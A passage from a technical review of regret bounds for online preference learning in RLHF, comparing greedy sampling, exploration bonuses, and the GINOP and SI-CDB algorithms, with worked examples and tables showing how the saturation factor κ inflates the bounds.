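| 10 | 1 | 10 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |
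| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | $7.2\times10^{86}$ | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | $3.5\times10^{96}$ |

A more careful treatment of the noise would probably reduce $\kappa^2$ to about $\kappa$, as in other proofs of this kind, but the exponential in $R_{\max}/\beta$ would remain. A large reward range therefore still worsens the bound for greedy sampling in two ways, through saturation and through the distance that the policy may move from the reference model.

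The first row looks easy because the penalty leaves little to learn. Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference model produces the better one 1% of the time, and the reward gap is 1. At $\beta = 1$, the best regularized policy produces the better response only 2.7% of the time. Without any training, the reference model loses only 0.007 per round by this measure. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy produces the better response 99.6% of the time, and the reference model loses 0.53.

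Both papers also cover general preferences, which need not come from a hidden reward. The target is a policy that does well against its strongest opponent, with the KL penalty applied to both policies. Because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the bounds depend on neither $R_{\max}$ nor $\kappa$, much like POPO's bound on preference regret. Wang and colleagues reduce the factor in this setting from $\eta e^{3\eta} + \eta^3 e^{9\eta}$ to $\eta e^{3\eta}$, which at $\eta = 1$ is a drop from about 8,100 to 20. These bounds do not directly limit lost reward.

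### Responses that the reference model rarely produces

Xie and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that exploration must be deliberate. In their two-response example, the better response has reference probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. Over $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, online DPO draws $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ responses, so the better response appears once on average and has about a 37% chance of never appearing.

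According to Xie and colleagues, iterative and offline DPO fail for the same reason. Training on the policy's own samples doesn't help if those samples never include a good response. The researchers distinguish this problem from the familiar complaint that offline methods train on text from an older model.

Greedy sampling has the same problem, even though its second response comes from the reference model, because that model also rarely produces the better response. In a variant of the example, the rewards are 1 and 0, $\eta = 10$, and the reference model produces the better response with probability $e^{-9}$, about once in 8,100 draws. The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and a flat one that scores both responses equally. Both fit the data equally well until the better response appears. If the learner chooses the flat one, its policy stays identical to the reference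 model.

After 4,050 rounds, there is still a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared. The learner loses about 0.13 per round, or roughly 530 in total. An exploration bonus would break the tie in favor of the true reward function. The next policy would then produce the better response 73% of the time, so the learner would probably see it within a round or two.

For other values of $\eta$, with the reference probability set to $e^{1-\eta}$, the same construction gives a regret of order $e^\eta/\eta$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor in their bound is necessary. This example implies that some exponential factor is necessary for their algorithm as stated, which may break ties in any way. It may be possible to lower $e^{2\eta}$ to something near $e^{\eta}$, but not to a polynomial.

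### Fixed and vanishing penalties

The two results are compatible because one is an upper bound that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, and the other is a lower bound that also grows exponentially but with a smaller exponent. They seem contradictory because Wu and colleagues hold $\beta$ fixed and study how regret grows with $T$, while Xie and colleagues study what happens as $\beta$ becomes small.

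Xie and colleagues had already noticed that the bounded ratio limits their coverability coefficient to at most about $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, where $V_{\max}$ bounds the policy's implicit reward. They call this bound trivial and remark that KL regularization does not by itself lead to exploration when $\beta$ is small. XPO's guarantee has no explicit exponential in $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ can shrink like a power of $1/T$, and the guarantee then applies to reward without the KL penalty. SE-POPO's theorem also needs $\beta$ to shrink toward zero.

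The greedy bounds become uninformative when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{T}$. At $T = 10{,}000$, the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$. Ignoring the other factors, the bound is smaller than $T$ only if $\beta$ exceeds $2/\log T$, which is about 0.14 for a million rounds. A developer could therefore lower the penalty $\beta$ as labels accumulate, but only very slowly.

A large $e^{\eta}$ is also hard to avoid when good responses are rare. If a response has reference probability $p$ and a reward 1 higher than the alternative, the best regularized policy produces it more than half the time only if $e^\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/p$. For a response that appears once in a million draws, $e^{2\eta}$ is then at least $10^{12}$. A developer who wants the model to adopt such a response must therefore choose a penalty so weak that the greedy guarantee is nearly useless. In practice, the reference model takes about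 $1/p$ draws to produce the response, which is a million in this example and far below the bound.

Whether an exploration bonus is worth adding depends mainly on how often the reference model already produces good responses. With 200,000 labels and one reference response in each comparison, a kind of answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts would turn up about 200 times, so greedy sampling should work without a bonus. A correct proof that the model finds once in ten million attempts would probably never reach an annotator. The small gains from bonuses in the chat experiments are consistent with good answers being common enough for greedy sampling, but those experiments did not measure how rare the best answers were.

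## Removing the exponential factor from the main term of the bound

SE-POPO's guarantee covers only its final policy, and the regret bounds for greedy sampling still contain exponential factors. In September 2026, two groups published bounds on ordinary reward regret whose main term, which grows like $\sqrt T$, has no exponential factor. Their proofs build on research into logistic bandits, where a learner picks one option at a time and sees a yes-or-no outcome such as a click.

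### Using the slope where it applies

The older bounds of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ come from the same double conversion as DEPO's. Their proofs use the smallest slope, $1/\kappa$, to estimate an option's score from its clicks, then the largest slope, ¼, to turn the error in that score into an error in click probability. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, pointed out that no single option has both slopes, so at least one of the two steps is loose.

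Suppose a learner has shown 10,000 users an option with a score of 10. The slope of the click probability at that score is 0.000045, so the estimated score has a standard error of about 1.5. This large error in the score changes the click probability by only about 0.0001. Converting it with a slope of ¼ would instead give an error of 0.37 in the click probability.

Faury and colleagues kept the two slopes together. They proved a concentration inequality that accounts for outcomes becoming less noisy as the curve flattens, and they measured uncertainty with the slope-weighted matrix $H$ that APO later used. Their first algorithm has regret of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which confirmed a conjecture by Filippi and colleagues. Their second has regret of order

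$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^2,$$

up to logarithms. The factor $\kappa$ no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$. If $\kappa = \sqrt T$, the original bound grows like $T$ and guarantees nothing, the first algorithm's bound grows like $T^{3/4}$, and the second's like $\sqrt T$.

The additive term remains because the learner doesn't know the true score and has to use the slope at its estimate. The slope changes by a factor of at most $e^{|z-z'|}$ between two scores $z$ and $z'$. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026), a later paper on logistic bandits, also uses this property. Once the estimated score is within 1 of the true score, the two slopes therefore differ by a factor of at most about 2.7. Until then, the learner may badly misjudge how much information its observations provide.

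Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, then reduced the main term to $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_\star}$, where $\kappa_\star$ is the inverse slope at the best option, and proved a matching lower bound. If users click on the best option once in 1,000 views, $\kappa_\star$ is about 1,000 and the main term shrinks by a factor of about 32. The flat curve helps here because options close to the best get almost as many clicks, so choosing one of them loses few clicks. The early phase, when the algorithm loses many clicks, can also be short. Its length depends on how often the algorithm plays options that are much worse than the best and almost never get a click. The additive term reaches $\kappa d^2$ only for unfavourable sets of options.

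### Why comparisons suit this method

These results measure regret in clicks, but in RLHF the loss is in reward. Near the best option, converting a loss in probability into a loss in reward means dividing by the slope of the probability curve there, which turns $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_\star}$ into $d\sqrt{\kappa_\star T}$. If annotators gave single responses a thumbs up or down, and the best response had a reward of 10, almost every good response would get a thumbs up and $\sqrt{\kappa_\star}$ would be about 148.

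With comparisons, $\sqrt{\kappa_\star}$ is always 2. When both responses are close to the best, their reward gap is close to 0 and the slope is close to its maximum of ¼, however high the two rewards are.

Both responses have to be good for this to work. Let $R_t$ be the sum of their shortfalls in reward from the best response. The gap between their rewards can't exceed $R_t$. If the best reward is 11 and the pair has rewards 10.8 and 10.5, then $R_t$ is 0.7, the gap is 0.3 and the slope is 0.244. If the learner instead compares the best response with the weak response W from the earlier example, $R_t$ is 11 and the slope is 0.000017. Regret that counts only the first response is zero in that round, although the label carries almost no information. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend bounding the shortfall of both responses even when only the first one matters.

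### From linear rewards to general ones

Di, He and Gu (2025) applied the method to comparisons with linear rewards in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the algorithm weights past comparisons by the estimated slope, and the main term of its regret bound is of order $dB^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for rewards between $-B$ and $B$. The full bound also allows for an adversary who falsifies some labels.

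*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) studies kernel rewards. A kernel specifies how similar the rewards of two options should be, so the learner can fit smooth curves instead of weighted sums of features. An earlier method had regret of order $\gamma_T\kappa^2\sqrt T$, where the information gain $\gamma_T$ takes the place of the number of features. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that Kayal and colleagues removed the dependence on $\kappa$ with an algorithm that works in phases.

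A general class of reward functions has no feature matrix, so theorists use the eluder dimension instead. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2025) showed in *Eluder Dimension: Localise It!* that the usual, global eluder dimension grows with $\kappa$, even for generalized linear models. Using it therefore brings the exponential factor back.

To see why, let $D_r(z)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities on a pair $z$ and those that a reward function $r$ predicts. A new pair $z_t$ is surprising at level $\omega$ if some $r$ satisfies

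$$\sum_{i<t} D_r(z_i) \le \omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_r(z_t) > \omega.$$

The global dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is surprising at the same level $\omega$, where $\omega$ can be any value above a small minimum. Saturation makes such sequences long. If the true gap is −10 and $r$ predicts −20, the divergence is only 0.0004. A reward function can make this error on 1,000 pairs with a total divergence of 0.4. If it then predicts a tie on another pair with a true gap of −10, that pair alone has a divergence of 0.69. In the earlier example with a million responses and 100 features, one response after another can be surprising in this way.

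Bakhtiari and colleagues proposed measuring the dimension only near the true reward function, where the slope hardly changes, and counting the remaining rounds separately. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object to how the proof counts these rounds for generalized linear models. The proof counts rounds in which the estimate is wrong about the option played, but the argument requires counting all rounds in which it is wrong about any option. That number can grow in proportion to $T$, which would make the bound useless.

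### Two rules for choosing a pair

Both algorithms from 2026 first fit a reward function $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood. They then keep a confidence set of all reward functions whose loss is within a threshold of the loss of $\hat r$.

SI-CDB, by Zhang and colleagues, first takes the response $a$ with the highest estimated reward. It then searches over opponents $b$ and plausible reward functions $r$ for the pair that maximises

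$$\hat r(b) + 2\Big[\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big) - \big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours a good opponent. The second favours one that could be much better, relative to $a$, than the current estimate suggests.

GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both responses at once by maximising

$$\hat r(y) + \hat r(y') + U(y,y'),$$

where $U(y,y')$ is the largest disagreement about the gap between $y$ and $y'$ among the plausible reward functions.

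For example, suppose the estimated rewards are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and −5 for W. The confidence set contains this estimate, a function that raises C's reward to 4, and another that raises W's to −1.

| Pair | Sum of estimated rewards | Uncertainty $U$ | GINOP's score | SI-CDB's score for the opponent of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A and B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
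| A and W | −2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 6 | – |
| B and W | −3 | 4 | 1 | – |
| C and W | −4 | 7 | 3 | – |

Both algorithms compare A with C, which may be the best response. A rule based only on uncertainty about the gap would compare C with W, even though every plausible reward function scores C at least 2 above W.

The settings differ slightly. SI-CDB receives a new prompt in each round, as in RLHF, while GINOP's theorem covers a single fixed set of options. Neither setting includes a KL penalty.

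### How GINOP's proof separates κ from the main term

GINOP's score makes the uncertainty $U$ an upper bound on the regret. Let $y^\star$ be the best response. If the true reward function is in the confidence set, then

$$r(y^\star)-r(y) \;\le\; \hat r(y^\star)-\hat r(y) + U(y^\star,y).$$

Replacing $y$ with $y^\star$ can't raise the score of the chosen pair, so

$$\hat r(y^\star)-\hat r(y) \;\le\; U(y,y') - U(y^\star,y').$$

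The same inequalities hold with $y$ and $y'$ exchanged. Adding all four cancels every term involving $y^\star$ and shows that $\rho$, the average shortfall of the two responses, is at most $U(y,y')$. The learner therefore needs to be accurate only about the pairs it compares.

The slope enters next. It is ¼ at a gap of 0 and changes by at most ¼ per unit of gap, and the gap is at most $2\rho$. Hence $\tfrac14 \le \sigma'(\Delta) + \tfrac12\rho$, which gives

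$$\sum_t \rho_t \;\le\; 2\sum_t \sqrt{\sigma'(\Delta_t)}\,U_t \;+\; \sqrt2\,\sum_t\sqrt{\rho_t}\,U_t.$$

The first sum weights each uncertainty by the slope at the pair compared, as Faury and colleagues did, and grows like $\sqrt T$ without $\kappa$. The second is at most $\sqrt{\sum_t\rho_t}\,\sqrt{\sum_t U_t^2}$. Its squared uncertainties have no slope weights, so bounding them costs a factor of $\kappa$. But the regret $\sum_t\rho_t$ appears on both sides, and solving for it moves $\kappa$ into a separate term:

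$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_\sigma\,T\,\log N} \;+\; \kappa\,d_\sigma^2\,\log N\Big).$$

$N$ is the number of reward functions in the class, or in a fine grid over it if the class is infinite. Regret here is the average of the two responses' shortfalls.

The new measure $d_\sigma$, the locally sensitive eluder dimension, changes what counts as a surprise. The total divergence on earlier pairs must still be small, at most $\varepsilon^2$, but the error on the new pair now has to satisfy

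$$\sigma'(\Delta)\,\big(\Delta_r-\Delta\big)^2 > \varepsilon^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap on that pair and $\Delta_r$ the gap that $r$ predicts. For small errors, this quantity is about twice the divergence. For large errors on saturated pairs, it is much smaller. If the true gap is 10 and $r$ predicts a tie, the divergence is 0.69 but the weighted error is 0.0045. Such pairs no longer create long sequences of surprises, and for linear rewards $d_\sigma$ is of order $d$ up to logarithms and a factor that grows linearly with the reward range.

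GINOP's regret for linear rewards is therefore of order $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^3$. The main term has the same order as the lower bound that Li, Zhao and Gu proved in 2024. One factor of $d$ in the additive term comes from a loose summation lemma. Adding up the surprises directly reduces this term to $\kappa d^2$, as in Faury and colleagues' bound.

For kernel rewards, the corresponding bound is $\gamma_T\sqrt T + \kappa\gamma_T^3$. With a Matérn kernel, a common choice with adjustable smoothness $\nu$, the additive term $\kappa\gamma_T^3$ grows more slowly than the main term only if $\nu$ exceeds 1.5 times the number of input dimensions. For a reward defined on 100-dimensional text embeddings, $\nu$ would have to exceed 150, which means an extremely smooth function.

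### SI-CDB's bound and its second factor of κ

SI-CDB's selection rule also bounds regret by errors on the compared pair. If $e_1$ is the error of $\hat r$ on the gap and $e_2$ the error of the optimistic function chosen with the opponent, the sum of the two shortfalls satisfies

$$R_t \le e_1 + 2e_2.$$

The proof then divides the rounds by whether both errors are at most a threshold $u$. When they are, $R_t$ is at most $3u$, and the true and estimated gaps are all within $4u$ of zero, so the slope is at least $\sigma'(4u)$. In each remaining round, $R_t$ could be as large as $4B$, and the proof bounds the number of these rounds. Only the analysis uses this division, and the algorithm never has to identify the accurate rounds. Since the accuracy condition concerns only the pair compared, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' objection to the earlier localization argument doesn't seem to apply.

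Zhang and colleagues keep the divergence as their measure of surprise but limit the level $\omega$ to a range $[\epsilon,\eta]$. On accurate rounds the divergence is at most $u^2/8$, so larger surprises don't matter there. For linear rewards, they obtain regret of order

$$d\sqrt{BT} + d^2B^2\kappa^2.$$

The main term is smaller than Di and colleagues' by a factor of $B$. The additive term is worse than GINOP's because it contains $\kappa^2$. The bound on the localized dimension holds only for $\eta$ up to $1/(4\kappa)$, so the proof sets $u = 1/\sqrt\kappa$. With $B = 5$, $u$ is 0.0067, so a round in which the estimated gap is off by 0.01 counts as inaccurate, and the proof assigns it the maximum loss of 20.

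The second factor of $\kappa$ in the additive term appears avoidable. The proof could split the rounds according to whether their divergence is below $1/(4\kappa)$, instead of by gap error. On the rounds below this threshold, both gap errors are at most 0.71 and the slope is at least 0.05, which is enough for the main term. The same counting lemma then limits the number of other rounds to order $\kappa$, which reduces the additive term to $d^2B^2\kappa$ without changing the algorithm.

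### A budget of 10,000 labels

With rewards between −5 and 5, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. The table shows the terms for 10,000 labels and ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is the regret of a learner that always makes the worst possible choice.

| Bound | Main term | Additive term | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINOP, average of both responses | 1,000 | 22 million | 100,000 |
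| SI-CDB, sum of both responses | 2,200 | $1.2\times10^{12}$ | 200,000 |

At this budget, neither theorem rules out a learner that never improves. GINOP's bound becomes informative only for reward ranges below about 3.5, where no response beats another more than 97% of the time, and the table uses a range of 10. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. Their main term supports this, but at a range of 10 and with $d^3$ in the additive term, the main term exceeds the additive term only after about $5\times10^{12}$ labels.

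Apart from the effect of $\kappa$, the algorithms as analysed would also learn slowly because the thresholds for their confidence sets are so large. For ten features, 10,000 labels and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in SI-CDB's proof give a threshold of about 48,000. A reward function that scores all responses equally has a loss of 0.69 per label, or about 6,900 in total, so the algorithm could not exclude it. Excluding it would take at least 80,000 labels, even if another reward function predicted every label perfectly. A practical version would need a much smaller threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

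The fully polynomial bound for SE-POPO, with its factor of $R_{\max}^7$, is not better at moderate ranges. The next table gives the number of labels needed to reduce the average shortfall to $\varepsilon$, again with $d = 10$ and without constants or logarithms.

| $R_{\max}$ | GINOP, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | SE-POPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | GINOP, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | SE-POPO, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
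|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 million | 780 million | 16 million | $7.8\times10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 220 million | $10^{11}$ | 2.2 billion | $10^{13}$ |
| 20 | $4.9\times10^{12}$ | $1.3\times10^{13}$ | $4.9\times10^{13}$ | $1.3\times10^{15}$ |
| 30 | $1.1\times10^{17}$ | $2.2\times10^{14}$ | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | $2.2\times10^{16}$ |

GINOP's additive term shrinks relative to SE-POPO's total as the target gets stricter, because dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10 multiplies the number of labels from that term by 10 and SE-POPO's total by 100. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, SE-POPO has the smaller bound only when the reward range exceeds about 21. This threshold falls to about 13 with the tighter exponent of 5 that SE-POPO's proof allows. The comparison favours SE-POPO in one respect, because it sets $d$ to ten for SE-POPO as well, although SE-POPO's $d$ can be far larger when only the rewards are linear.

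### Whether the additive term is necessary

Neither paper proves a lower bound on the additive term. Abeille and colleagues' lower bound for logistic bandits covers only the main term of the regret.

Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) construct logistic bandit problems in which $\kappa$ is so large relative to $T$ that every algorithm's regret grows almost in proportion to $T$. Faury and colleagues note that this is consistent with their own bound, because its $\kappa d^2$ term is then at least as large as $T$. Some regret from a large $\kappa$ is therefore unavoidable in problems where the learner chooses one option at a time.

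The result doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a learner can still get an informative label by comparing two poor options. In the example with a million responses and 100 features, every response except one almost always loses to the sampler's response, so the learner gets little information from comparing against it. But if the million directions are random, the rewards of two ordinary responses typically differ by only 2 or 3. Annotators would be unsure which was better, and each label would provide evidence about all the weights. A learner that can pair these responses could probably estimate the weights with a number of labels that grows polynomially with the number of features.

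SE-POPO provides further evidence that regret of order $\kappa$ is avoidable when the set of responses is small and has no structure. Running it first and then keeping its final policy gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ times a polynomial in the reward range. After $T = \kappa$ rounds, this is $\kappa^{2/3}$ times a polynomial, which is less than $\kappa$ when the range is large enough. This argument doesn't settle whether regret of order $\kappa$ is avoidable for linear or more general rewards, where SE-POPO's own dimension can be exponentially large.

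### GINOP's simulations

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP on synthetic problems with 30 options, over 2,000 rounds and 20 trials. With linear rewards and 10, 15 or 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than the algorithms of Saha, of Bengs and colleagues, and of Li, Zhao and Gu. The rewards lay between −2 and 2, so $\kappa$ was at most 57 and saturation was mild. GINOP also beat two neural-network methods on a cosine-shaped reward between −1 and 1, where $\kappa$ is at most 9.5. For that test, the paper does not specify which class of reward functions GINOP fitted. If GINOP fitted the class of cosines, it had a considerable advantage over the networks, which had to learn the shape.

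The kernel experiment is a harder test of saturation. It uses the Ackley function, a standard optimization benchmark with many local optima. As printed, the function's values at the 30 options differ by up to about 12.5, which gives a $\kappa$ of about 260,000 unless the researchers rescaled them. GINOP clearly outperformed two earlier methods and had regret similar to Kayal and colleagues' algorithm. This suggests that the additive term can greatly overstate the regret from learning, at least with a one-dimensional input and a kernel suited to the problem.

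Zhang and colleagues report no experiments with SI-CDB, and neither paper includes a test on a language model. Both selection rules require a search over all responses and all plausible reward functions, which is impossible for text. For SI-CDB, Zhang and colleagues outline an approximation that updates the reward model with a few gradient steps per round and alternates between improving the opponent and the optimistic reward function. Their guarantee doesn't cover this approximation because it assumes exact optimization. A developer could also apply either rule to a small set of sampled responses, with an ensemble of reward models in place of the confidence set.
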